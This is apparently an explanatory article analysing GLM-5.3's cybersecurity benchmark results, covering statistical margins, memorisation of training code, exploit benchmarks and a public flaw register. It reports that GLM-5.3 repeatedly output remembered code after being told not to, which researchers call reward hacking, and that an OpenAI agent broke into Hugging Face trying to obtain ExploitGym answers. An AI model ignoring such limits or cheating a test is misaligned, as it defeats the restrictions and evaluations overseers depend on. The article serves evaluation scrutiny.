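Suppose the models disagreed on 100 tasks, with GLM-5.3 passing 55 of them and Mythos 5 passing the other 45. If the models were equally good, each of these tasks would be like a fair coin toss, and 100 tosses split 55 to 45 or more unevenly over a third of the time. A lead of 10 tasks would therefore be weak evidence that GLM-5.3 is better. The same lead would be strong evidence if the models had disagreed on only 12 tasks and GLM-5.3 had passed 11 of them, because 12 tosses rarely split that unevenly.

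The usual form of this calculation is McNemar's test. If two models disagree on D tasks, chance alone produces a lead of up to about 1.96 × √D in 95% of cases. A lead of 10 tasks exceeds that only if D is 26 or less, and a lead of 11 only if D is 31 or less. GLM-5.3's lead would therefore be statistically significant only if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 30 of the 1,507 tasks.

Z.ai and Anthropic published only totals for their runs, so the number of disagreements is unknown. GLM-5.3 failed 233 or 234 tasks and Mythos 5 failed 244. For there to be fewer than 30 disagreements, Mythos 5 would have had to fail about 96% of the tasks that GLM-5.3 failed. If the two models' failures were unrelated, there would be about 400 disagreements, and a lead would have to be about 40 tasks to be significant.

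The truth must lie between these extremes. Some of CyberGym's tasks are hard for every model and some are faulty, which will have produced many shared failures. But an overlap of 96% is very unlikely. When Ding and Wu ran GLM-5.3 for their audit, it failed 221 tasks, and the audit had found no fault in 117 of them. There is no obvious reason why a model from another company, with different training, would fail almost exactly the same tasks.

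The gap between two tests of GLM-5.3 was larger than the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5. In Ding and Wu's run, GLM-5.3 passed 1,286 tasks, 12 to 13 more than in Z.ai's. At least that many tasks must have had different results in the two runs, and probably many more, because gains on some tasks would have offset losses on others. The cause may have been luck or a difference in settings.

The larger gaps in the table are more reliable. GLM-5.3 leads Kimi K3 by 4.5 points, well outside the margin for independent samples, which is about 2.7 points for that pair. Its leads over Qwen3.8-Max and Opus 4.8 are also well outside the margin. It scored 7.3 points higher than GLM-5.2, a gain of about 110 tasks, which chance can't plausibly explain. Differences between harnesses could still account for part of the leads over other companies' models. The gain over GLM-5.2 is the most reliable of these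 results because Z.ai had good reason to test its own two models the same way.

These calculations also assume that every pass and fail was scored correctly, although the audit attributed 89 of GLM-5.3's passes to the wrong flaw. Mythos 5 must have some such passes too, and a difference of a dozen between the two models' counts would be enough to create or erase the lead.

### The leaderboard, other scores and the end of CyberGym at Anthropic

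GLM-5.3 was not on CyberGym's public leaderboard when noze checked it for its article *GLM-5.3* on 18 August, four days after the announcement. The leaderboard then had 50 entries at Level 1, including GLM-5.1, GLM-5 and GLM-4.7. noze argued that a figure in a company's announcement carries less weight than one on the benchmark maintainers' leaderboard.

An entry for GLM-5.3 would most likely have been Z.ai's own measurement again, though, because the company had submitted those earlier results itself, under its Chinese name Zhipu. A submission can still bring scrutiny of the method. Tencent first obtained 85.1% with GLM-5.1. After discussing the result with the CyberGym team, it realised that in part of the run the agents had received feedback from the patched program, which is against the rules. When Tencent replaced that feedback with the reviewing agent described above, the score fell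 by 1.1 points to 84.0%, a bigger difference than GLM-5.3's lead over Mythos 5.

Ding and Wu's 85.3% supports Z.ai's score better than a leaderboard entry would have, because people outside the company obtained it. It is good evidence that GLM-5.3 scores about 85% on CyberGym. It doesn't help establish whether GLM-5.3 beats Mythos 5, because Ding and Wu didn't run the two models side by side.

Z.ai's claim to the best result so far was wrong. On 22 June, almost eight weeks before the announcement, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) had reported a score of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work that OpenAI gives only to vetted defenders. The ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. OpenAI specified that the 85.6% came from a single model, so it is natural to compare it with GLM-5.3's score. Restricted access can't be why Z.ai left it out, because access to Mythos 5 was restricted too.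 GPT-5.5-Cyber's lead over GLM-5.3 is 16 or 17 tasks, which is also too small to show which model is better, but its reported score was still the higher of the two.

Like Tencent's, the scores above 90% that depthfirst mentions are probably results for whole systems. Such results can't be compared with the score of a model run in a general-purpose tool such as Claude Code.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without a CyberGym score, explaining in the model's system card that it had retired the benchmark "due to saturation". Mythos 5.2 appears to have no published score either.

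One of Anthropic's internal tests suggests that a CyberGym score for Mythos 5.1 would have revealed little. The test gives a model a fully patched program and a starting point for feeding it inputs, and the model has to find a flaw without any hints. It covers about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. Mythos 5 caused at least a memory error in 80.0% of cases, Opus 5 in 79.4% and Mythos 5.1 in 78.7%. Anthropic considers the three roughly equal at this stage. Mythos 5.1 led only in the exploitation stage, where it reached the top grade on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5.

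A better way to compare GLM-5.3 with its rivals at confirming flaws would be to run each model several times in the same harness, on flaws too recent to be in CyberGym. CyberBench, a benchmark from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, does some of this. It uses flaws from after the period CyberGym covers and a single simple harness, mini-swe-agent. It keeps CyberGym's pass rule and also has models write a patch, which it tests on hidden inputs by comparing the patch's behaviour with that of the developers' own fix.

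## Whether GLM-5.3 finds flaws or remembers them: Irregular's experiments

Every flaw in CyberGym was public knowledge long before Z.ai finished training GLM-5.3. The model may therefore have passed some tasks by recalling code or bug reports from its training data instead of analysing the code supplied. In October 2026 the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 often drew on remembered code when it searched open-source software for flaws. Irregular did not run CyberGym, though, and it had seen the same behaviour in closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Its findings are a good reason to doubt that the 84.5% score measures only skill at analysis, but a much weaker reason to think that Mythos 5 was really ahead.

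### What a model could remember

The flaws that Wang and colleagues collected for CyberGym became public between January 2017 and April 2025. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 almost sixteen months after the last disclosure. By then anyone could download the flawed and repaired versions of the affected programs, along with the developers' notes on the repairs. AI companies train on large amounts of public code. Z.ai trained the base model of GLM-5, GLM-5.3's direct ancestor, on 27 trillion tokens, prioritizing code and reasoning early on, according to the paper *GLM-5*.

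A model can't have seen a benchmark in training if its training data ended before the benchmark appeared. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which tests whether language models can estimate how well AI agents do on security benchmarks, uses this argument to rule out prior exposure to CyberGym for two American models. It doesn't make the argument for GLM-5, which Z.ai released after CyberGym was online, and GLM-5.3 is newer than GLM-5.

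Suppose the photo viewer from the earlier example were one of CyberGym's programs. A model might have memorized the repair itself, a code change that added a check on an image's dimensions, which would help with only that task. Or it might be thoroughly familiar with the viewer's code, which would help with every task on the viewer and also with finding new flaws. A pass on CyberGym doesn't show whether the model had memorized the repair, was familiar with the code, or had never seen the viewer before.

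Cutting off the internet stops a model from looking up answers during a test. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites an experiment with hacking puzzles in which web search raised an agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of the agent's answers came from published solutions. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 no web tools and allowed access only to a few sites for installing software. But these restrictions can't stop a model from using what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters.

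A developer can try to keep test material out of the training data. *MiST* (2026), which trains language models for cybersecurity, deleted any training sample that shared 13 consecutive words with one of its benchmarks. Together with other checks, this removed about 3.78% of the samples. The method suits quiz questions better than CyberGym, where each task includes the source code of a whole program. Keeping all that code out would mean excluding 188 popular projects from training and losing a lot of good code.

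### Flaws planted in open-source code

Irregular's first experiment tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that the researchers had added to open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined.

Memory could help a model find a flaw even when the flaw was invented for a test. No bug report about it existed for the model to learn from, but a model that can write out the original code from memory can compare it with the altered version. If the testers had deleted the photo viewer's check on image dimensions, a model that remembered the check would notice it was missing and have the right answer without working out why the code was dangerous.

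Irregular's researchers, with the help of an AI agent, got the 80% by reviewing transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did in each run. The remembered code gave GLM-5.3 an early clue in some runs and only supported a finding the model had already reached in others. The 80% includes both, so the share of successes that depended on memory must be lower, unless the model also used remembered code without writing it down, which a transcript review would miss.

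Pogorelec does not give the number of transcripts, which affects how precise the 80% is. With 20 transcripts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, while with 200 the range would narrow to between 74% and 85%.

The published figure covers only successful runs, but judging how much recall helped also requires the failed ones. If GLM-5.3 also wrote out remembered code in 80% of its failures, it may do this all the time, with little effect on the result. If it did so in only 20% of them, recall probably helped a great deal.

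Even so, reading transcripts is a better way to detect recall than most, because it can sometimes show whether a model earned a particular success. The usual methods look for statistical signs of memorisation across a whole benchmark, and *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* points out that they can't settle the question for any single success. Nobody outside Z.ai and Anthropic can read the transcripts of their CyberGym runs, because the companies gave only totals.

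A model can also find a planted flaw by comparing the program with a version it recalls from training. This would not work for a naturally occurring flaw that is still unknown, because every public copy of the code contains it, including the copies in the training data. Results from planted flaws can therefore overstate how well a model would find new ones, a concern Irregular raised about its own test.

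### Remembered code after a ban

GLM-5.3 broke no rules in the first experiment, because Irregular had not told it to avoid remembered code. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly prohibited the model from outputting code from memory. GLM-5.3 repeatedly output remembered code word for word anyway, and used it to reach correct answers. The word "cheated" in Pogorelec's headline fits these tests but not the first experiment.

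The tests give fairly clear evidence that GLM-5.3 doesn't reliably follow a restriction that gets in the way of a correct answer. A model can't choose to forget code, and it may not always be able to tell code it remembers from code it has just worked out. But Irregular had banned only the output of remembered code, and a verbatim copy is easy to recognise. The only indication of how often the model broke the restriction is the word "repeatedly". Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the report, according to AsiaOne.

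Irregular's researchers called the behaviour a form of reward hacking, in which a model produces the expected result by getting around a condition central to the task. They warned that training could make it worse. If the program that grades a reinforcement-learning task checks only the answer, a run that breaks an instruction gets the same reward as one that follows it, so training reinforces both. This could be how GLM-5.3 learned the behaviour, but Irregular's tests can't show that.

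CyberGym also scores only the submitted file. To rule out recall, a tester would have to read the transcripts or use code that the model had never seen. Adding a sentence to the instructions would not be enough.

The finding matters outside benchmarks because companies also restrict what AI agents may do, for example by listing systems to leave alone. Irregular advised organisations to test how reliably a model obeys such limits before giving it more access, and to monitor its reasoning and actions as well as its results.

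### Thirteen simulated attacks

Recall is less likely to explain the results of the third part of the study. Irregular ran the published version of GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios from CyScenarioBench, its own test of whether a model can plan and carry out an attack in several stages. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular's August post about problems in one of its most advanced test sets, describes scenarios of this kind. Each one simulates a full computer environment, is based on real attack patterns and gives the model an objective. Each stage depends on the one before, so a model that does well on single tasks can still fail the whole scenario.

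GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In those three, it got into protected services, worked across several machines and obtained the target data. It refused none of the tasks.

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* explains that the firm keeps the design of its evaluations private and avoids overlap with public challenges, to make it harder for a model to complete a scenario by remembering a published solution. GLM-5.3 will still have used general knowledge of networks and common software, as a human expert would. But it also had to choose between attack routes and recover when one failed, in an environment built for the test.

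GLM-5.2 had completed none of the CyScenarioBench challenges in July. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model often finished the reconnaissance or an early stage but failed to complete the rest of the attack. It did better on Atomic Tasks, Irregular's set of short technical problems, solving three that required several steps of exploitation. On FrontierCyber, which involves open-ended research on real targets, it made partial progress but solved nothing. Irregular judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but less reliable, and weaker than all three on CyScenarioBench.

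GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so Z.ai's additional post-training probably accounts for most of the change from zero scenarios to three. Three is a small number, so luck could also have contributed. But the improvement fits a pattern Irregular had already seen in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

"At least once" is a generous standard, since a model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten gets the same credit as one that always succeeds. It is still a sensible standard for judging danger. Irregular argues, in a summary on its *Publications* page, that a low success rate may look reassuring even when an attacker could keep trying. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though AsiaOne notes that the tests were not identical. Irregular's scenarios therefore separate GLM-5.3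 from the leading American models far more clearly than CyberGym does.

### Comparing older flaws with newer ones

Several research groups have tested for recall by comparing a model's results on flaws from before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. If remembering old bug reports raises the score, the model should do worse on the later flaws.

Wang and colleagues made this comparison on CyberGym in 2025 for four models:

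| Model | Success on flaws from before its cutoff | Success on flaws from after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

Three of the models did slightly better on the newer flaws. GPT-4.1 did noticeably worse, but the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.11 or 0.13, depending on the test). Wang and colleagues concluded that recall had little effect.

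The samples of newer flaws are too small to support much more than that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rates on older and newer flaws differ by 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Recall could have contributed 6 points to its score on the older flaws, half of that score, without showing up in the comparison.

Wang and colleagues also argued that memorisation was unlikely because scores at the time were low, and a model that knew the answers would have passed more often. That was reasonable when the best models passed fewer than one task in four, but it no longer applies to a model that passes 84.5%.

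They had better evidence from Level 0, where the model gets no description of the flaw. GPT-4.1 reproduced 5 of the 142 flaws disclosed after its cutoff, which it can't have remembered. That is 3.5%, almost exactly its rate on the whole benchmark at that level.

Later studies have produced similar results. Shi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between older and newer flaws on CyberGym-E2E, even after adding some tasks with more recent disclosure dates. *SEC-bench* (2025), another benchmark of real flaws, tested two older models on 15 flaws from before the cutoff and 15 from after it, and neither model was consistently better on the older ones. When the models had to write patches, GPT-4o scored 6.7 points higher on the newer flaws and Claude 3 Haiku scored 6.7 points lower, a difference of one task in each case.

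Results were different for hacking puzzles. *CTFusion* (2026) tested AI agents on an established public set of puzzles and on new ones from live competitions. GPT-4.1 solved 16.9% of the public set but only 7.1% of the live puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored more than twice as high on the public set. The training data may have included published solutions, or the live puzzles may have been harder, and the researchers could not separate the two effects.

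None of these comparisons included GLM-5.3, and CyberGym is now too old for such a comparison. The closest substitute is Ding and Wu's breakdown, in which GLM-5.3 passed 92.1% of the 139 more recent tasks and 84.6% of the 1,368 older ones. If the model had mainly relied on bug reports that had been online for years, it should have done better on the older tasks. But the more recent flaws had probably also become public before its training ended, and the two groups may differ in difficulty or in how many tasks are faulty.

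Comparing results by date can show whether a model remembers particular flaws, but not whether it remembers the surrounding code. A flaw disclosed last month may be in code that has hardly changed for ten years. Irregular planted its flaws itself, so no model could have read about them, and a comparison by date would have ruled out memory for all of them. Yet remembered code contributed to most of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The date comparisons and Irregular's experiment are compatible because they test for different kinds of memory.

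### What recall means for the 84.5%

Irregular's 80% comes from a different task and includes runs in which the model had already found the flaw, so the 17% left after taking 80% off GLM-5.3's score is not a measure of its real ability.

Recall probably helps less on CyberGym than it did in Irregular's test. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by comparison, and may then have little left to do. On CyberGym, the description already gives the flaw's rough location, but the model still has to write a file that triggers it. Memory is less useful for that, because nearly two-thirds of the recorded inputs are longer than 100 bytes, and many are in binary formats that a model is unlikely to have memorized.

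The Level 3 results support the same conclusion. GPT-4.1 was given the patch and more additional information than a model could normally recall, yet it still failed more than four tasks in five. This is only a rough guide, because a stronger model would make better use of the same information, but it does show that knowing how a flaw was repaired and triggering it are separate problems.

Recall is also a poor explanation for GLM-5.3's lead over Mythos 5. Pogorelec does not name the closed models in which Irregular saw the behaviour, but Anthropic had the same opportunity as Z.ai to train on these projects. If recall raises both scores, it could favour either model. The lead is only 10 or 11 tasks, and either model could gain that many through better recall of a few programs.

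Recall does limit how far the score applies to other software. Much of the software that companies depend on is private, and a model can't have memorised code that wasn't in its training data. GLM-5.3 may do considerably worse on private code than on binutils or Ghostscript. But a model's familiarity with the code is an advantage for people who maintain or attack well-known open-source programs.

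There is some evidence that Z.ai's models can also cope with unfamiliar targets. *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, a 2026 blog post, reports that the earlier GLM-5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on an internal test built from vulnerabilities the testers had found themselves, including one at a major American bank. If the testers had kept those flaws private, neither model could have remembered them. The three scenarios GLM-5.3 completed are stronger evidence, because they tested GLM-5.3 itself in an environment that Irregular had built.

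A more direct test would be to give GLM-5.3 only the descriptions from CyberGym, without source code, and ask it to write the repaired functions. Testers could then compare its pass rates on the programs it remembered well and on those it didn't. They could also rename and rearrange the code so that it behaves the same but no longer matches anything in the training data. The size of any drop in the score would show how much of the 84.5% had come from memory, and running Mythos 5 on the same altered code would show whether Mythos 5 depended less on memory.

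## The benchmarks on which GLM-5.3 trailed: ExploitBench and ExploitGym

GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is small enough to be luck, but it trailed Mythos 5 on the two exploitation tests in the same table by margins too large to explain that way. Mythos 5 scored 23.6 points higher on ExploitBench and, with a six-hour limit per task, built nearly twice as many working exploits on ExploitGym. The scores below come from Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, and the last column converts the six-hour counts into shares of ExploitGym's 869 tasks.

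| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym, two hours | ExploitGym, six hours | Share at six hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 78.0% | 181 | 247 | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 216 | 293 | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 105 | 130 | 15% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40.0% | 80 | 120 | 14% |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 36 | 70 | 8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 29 | 39 | 4% |

GLM-5.3 built more than three times as many exploits as GLM-5.2. It also built more than Opus 4.8, Fable 5's fallback model, though its lead of 10 exploits at six hours could be due to chance.

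### Sixteen steps on 41 browser flaws

All 41 flaws in ExploitBench are in V8, the part of Chrome, Edge and many other programs that runs the JavaScript code in web pages. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, argue that a single pass or fail can't show where a model gets stuck between crashing a program and controlling it. They therefore divided the work into 16 steps, in five groups:

- running the flawed code (two steps)
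- triggering the flaw, so that the vulnerable version behaves differently from the repaired one (three steps)
- gaining some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier around the data that a page's scripts may use (four steps)
- reading and changing memory outside the sandbox (five steps)
- taking over the program and running code of the attacker's choice (two steps)

The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch, but no input that triggers the flaw. An attacker is in a similar position when a patch is public but many people haven't installed it yet. V8's normal defences stay on. The model has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one action, and can submit any number of files during them. It keeps credit for every step it has demonstrated. A program checks each step using values that change from run to run, so the model can't pass by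 printing an expected answer.

The score is the average share of the steps completed. GLM-5.3's 54.4% is about 8.7 of the 16 steps per flaw, but very different results could produce that average. A model that got nearly to the edge of the sandbox on every flaw would score about 54%. So would a model that built a complete exploit for 14 of the 41 flaws and only triggered the other 27.

Z.ai didn't publish how many complete exploits GLM-5.3 built. Anthropic published that number for its own models in the Claude Opus 5 system card. In 410 runs per model, Opus 4.8 scored 40% and built 2 complete exploits, Opus 5 scored 70% and built 99, and Mythos 5 scored 78% and built 132. GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% falls between those of Opus 4.8, which almost never completed an exploit, and Opus 5, which did so in about a quarter of its runs. The score alone therefore doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 could complete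 an exploit in V8.

GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5 by 23.6 points, which is too large a gap to be chance even with a sample of only 41 flaws. Chance matters most if a model gets either full marks or nothing on each flaw, and even then the 95% margin of error for the difference between two independent tests would be about 20 points.

The results may not carry over to other software, since V8 is a single, unusually well-defended program. Models could also benefit from recall, because the flaws are public and experts have published exploits for some of them. But recall doesn't explain everything a strong model does here. Cheng and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Mythos Preview built a much more reliable exploit than any that was public. Lee and another expert had once discussed the same plan privately and dismissed it as too complex.

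### Complete exploits on 869 flaws

ExploitGym covers far more software than ExploitBench and gives no partial credit. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 898 tasks, of which 520 are on ordinary programs (mostly from the same source as CyberGym's), 185 are on V8 and 193 are on the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system.

The test begins roughly where CyberGym ends. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has to turn that input into an exploit that runs unauthorized code. As proof, it must retrieve a secret string that it couldn't reach otherwise. An AI judge then reads the record of the run to check that the exploit used the described flaw.

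In the first tests, in spring 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 tasks within two hours, GPT-5.5 on 120, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 on 4. GLM-5.1 also refused to continue on 23 tasks for safety reasons, and a refusal counts as a failure.

Unlike ExploitBench, ExploitGym normally switches off the standard defences. Wang and colleagues reran the successful tasks with the defences on, and Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Z.ai doesn't mention changing this setting, so GLM-5.3's 130 exploits probably worked against programs without these defences. The number that would also work against fully defended programs is likely to be much lower, both for GLM-5.3 and for its rivals.

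### The source of the rivals' scores

Z.ai itself ran Kimi K3 on ExploitGym, but the American companies' scores seem to come mostly from their own tests. The ExploitBench scores for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 match those in Anthropic's June system card, which has no ExploitGym results. Anthropic added ExploitGym in the Opus 5 system card, where a chart of Mythos 5's successes at two and six hours is the likely source of the 181 and 247.

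OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol match Z.ai's on ExploitGym but not on ExploitBench, where OpenAI reported 73.5% and Z.ai lists 76.5%. The source of the higher figure is unclear. Sol is far ahead of GLM-5.3 with either score.

Z.ai's and Anthropic's test conditions were more alike on ExploitBench than on CyberGym. Both companies allowed 300 turns and credited a model with every step it reached in any of three runs. Z.ai used Claude Code, while Anthropic used the benchmark's own harness and prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. These prompts raised Mythos 5's average only slightly, from 10.44 steps per run to 10.75, or about two percentage points.

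Other settings can affect scores much more. GPT-5.5 scored 34% when Anthropic tested it and 47.9% when OpenAI did. OpenAI used five runs and let the model keep its earlier reasoning from turn to turn, which may explain part of the difference. That 14-point difference is more than half of GLM-5.3's deficit, so the exact size of the deficit is uncertain. It is much more certain that GLM-5.3 trailed, because Z.ai chose the model's settings and had no reason to choose ones that would lower its score.

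### What "two hours" meant

Under a time limit, how much an AI model can write depends on the speed of the computers running it. Slowness may have hurt Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5.1, in the first ExploitGym tests. It sent about two requests a minute, the slowest rate of the seven models, and its average run lasted 118 of the 120 minutes allowed.

Z.ai calculated a time for GLM-5.3 instead of using clock time. It worked out how long the model's responses would have taken at a published speed, then added the time spent on everything else, such as running programs. Artificial Analysis, a company that measures AI models, gave the speeds as 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3, 47 for Qwen3.8-Max and 40 for Kimi K3.

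Suppose that 20 minutes of a two-hour task go on running programs. That leaves 100 minutes, or 6,000 seconds, for the model's responses. If generating tokens takes up all of that time, the allowances are:

GLM-5.3: 6,000 × 115 = 690,000 tokens

Kimi K3: 6,000 × 40 = 240,000 tokens

GLM-5.3 can therefore write almost three times as much as Kimi K3 in the same nominal two hours. The calculated time can also differ from the real time. If Z.ai's computers actually produced 60 tokens a second during the test, GLM-5.3 would need more than three hours to write 690,000 tokens, but Z.ai would count only 100 minutes. If Z.ai had assumed 60 tokens a second in its calculation, GLM-5.3 would have run out of time after 360,000 tokens.

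This method is reasonable for estimating what a customer could get done in two hours, but less suitable for comparing skill, because a faster model gets more attempts at the problem. Assuming the same proportion of time spent running programs, Kimi K3 could write about 720,000 tokens in six hours, close to GLM-5.3's allowance for two. GLM-5.3 built 105 exploits in two hours and Kimi K3 built 70 in six, so GLM-5.3 leads by 35 on this comparison, compared with 69 when both models have a nominal two hours.

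The American companies measured time differently. Anthropic describes its limits as clock time. OpenAI ran its models on a faster version of its service than the public one, so GPT-5.6 Sol could do more work in two hours than it could for a paying customer. The runs stayed within the limits, but some would have exceeded them at public speeds.

None of this is likely to explain GLM-5.3's deficit. Giving it six hours instead of two added only 25 exploits, while Mythos 5 gained 66 from its own extra time. Mythos 5 had also built more exploits after two hours (181) than GLM-5.3 had after six (130). Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in two earlier models. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still succeeding on new tasks well after the second hour.

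Lee and Brumley limited turns rather than clock time because a time limit penalises models with slow providers. They point out that the number of turns in the first ExploitGym tests varied about eightfold between models. Speed explains only part of that difference, since the fastest model made about 2.6 times as many requests per minute as the slowest. Claude Opus 4.7, which took the fewest turns, often gave up early because it judged that the flaw couldn't be exploited, and its runs averaged 14 minutes. A turn limit instead favours models that reason at length before each action, because they get more done per turn.

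### Impossible tasks and unintended flaws

Nobody knows how many of ExploitGym's tasks are solvable. The benchmark includes real flaws without requiring proof that each one can lead to a full exploit, and most of its tasks have no known solution. This reduces the risk that a model has memorised the answers, but it also means that some failures were unavoidable. A model that correctly concludes that a flaw can't be exploited scores zero, the same as one that misses a possible exploit, even though the correct conclusion would help a defender decide which repairs are urgent.

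ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that they thought 60–70% of the flaws could be exploited with the defences off. At the midpoint of that range, about 565 of the 869 tasks would be solvable, and GLM-5.3 would have solved 23% of those and Mythos 5 44%. This correction raises both scores but doesn't change the ratio between them. It matters less for ExploitBench, whose 41 flaws are all known or strongly suspected to allow a full exploit.

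Models also succeed on ExploitGym by using a flaw other than the intended one. In the first tests, Mythos Preview retrieved the secret string in 226 tasks but, according to the judge, used the intended flaw in only 157. GPT-5.5 retrieved it in 210 and used the intended flaw in 120. When Wang and colleagues read some of the runs, they found that the model had usually come across a more useful flaw nearby. In a few cases, it had abandoned the intended flaw as unworkable and searched for another.

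An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the official counts understate what these models can do to a vulnerable program. The two models were much closer on total break-ins (226 and 210) than on official successes (157 and 120). Z.ai published only one count for each time limit, so the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 in total break-ins is unknown.

The official count also depends on the judge. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 judged its own exploits. Z.ai doesn't name its judge. The benchmark's creators had checked two AI judges against human experts on 58 runs. The judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time. The one based on Opus 4.6 made two mistakes, both among the 28 exploits that had used an unrelated flaw, so it wrongly accepted about 7% of them. If Mythos 5 built 100 exploits through unrelated flaws and wrongly accepted the same share, its count would be about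 7 too high, which is small compared with its lead of 117.

ExploitGym scores from different months may be based on different sets of tasks. Huang (2026) explains in *When the Model Cheats by Hacking the Exam* that the public version has 869 of the original 898 tasks. It leaves out 18 tasks on ordinary programs, 4 on V8 and 7 on the Linux kernel. Z.ai, Anthropic and OpenAI all used the smaller set for the results compared here, so the change doesn't affect their ranking, but it does affect comparisons with the first tests. For example, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks in the original set (17.5%), and Mythos 5 succeeded on 181 in the public set (20.8%).

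Z.ai limited GLM-5.3's network access on both benchmarks, as it had on CyberGym. Huang reports that the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July was taking ExploitGym and trying to get the answers, which shows why such limits are needed.

### Level on CyberGym, far apart on exploits

CyberGym's saturation can hide real differences between strong models. Epoch AI saw the same effect in June, when commentators disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. Scores on many of the benchmarks first used to compare the two were close to the highest attainable, and some of the results came from an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

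Epoch combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index, the Cyber-ECI, which places models on a single scale even if they were run on different benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks involve building exploits. On this scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was about three. The estimates are rough, with 90% ranges of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. ExploitBench and ExploitGym were among the benchmarks that contributed most to Mythos Preview's result.

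GLM-5.3 came out two months after the index, but the first tests of the older models give a rough idea of where it would stand. It built working exploits for 12.1% of ExploitGym's tasks in two hours, compared with 13.4% for GPT-5.5 and 17.5% for Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4%, above both of GPT-5.5's scores but well below the 69% Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview. So in August, GLM-5.3 was probably close to GPT-5.5 at building exploits and had not caught up with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners had been using since April.

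Saturation is only part of the explanation, because exploiting a flaw also takes more steps in a row than confirming it. Suppose an exploit needs eight steps. A model with a 90% chance of completing each one will finish 43% of the time, while a model with an 80% chance will finish only 17% of the time. The first model builds about two and a half times as many exploits, even though the two are close on any single step. This is only an illustration, since real steps aren't equally hard or independent of one another.

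A test that Anthropic developed with Mozilla, Firefox's maker, comes close to showing this directly. It gives a model known crashes in an old version of Firefox and records partial progress and complete exploits over 250 runs. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 made at least partial progress in 90.0% of runs and Opus 5 in 87.2%, but Mythos 5 completed an exploit in 88.4% of runs and Opus 5 in only 52.4%. Opus 4.8 made at least partial progress in 68.8% of runs but completed an exploit in 8.8%.

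Mythos 5.1 has since widened the gap. Anthropic reports that it built complete exploits in 98.0% of the Firefox runs. On ExploitBench, it built 222 complete exploits in 410 runs, compared with 132 for Mythos 5.

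## Flaws found in real software: Z.ai's public register

Besides its benchmark scores, Z.ai offered evidence from software in current use. On the day of the announcement, its public register, *披露账本* ("disclosure ledger"), listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them in the two most serious grades. The totals were the same on 18 August. The register is fairly good evidence that security teams can find new flaws with the help of GLM models. It can't show what GLM-5.3 does alone, because outside teams submitted most of the entries and older models probably contributed to some.

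### How serious the flaws are

Reports disagreed about the 1,097. Axios described more than 1,000 of the flaws as critical or high. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) called them "medium-to-high", as did *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). The register gives a count for each grade, which settles the question:

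| Severity | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 107 | 4.4% |
| High | 990 | 40.6% |
| Medium | 1,286 | 52.8% |
| Low | 53 | 2.2% |

Critical and high flaws total 1,097, so Axios was right. Medium and high flaws total 2,276. Almost 98% of the flaws were medium or higher, not about half, as SiliconANGLE wrote. *Китайская GLM-5.3 против Claude Mythos 5* (Antipov, 2026) gives the correct numbers, but its subheading mentions more than a thousand critical errors, about ten times the actual number.

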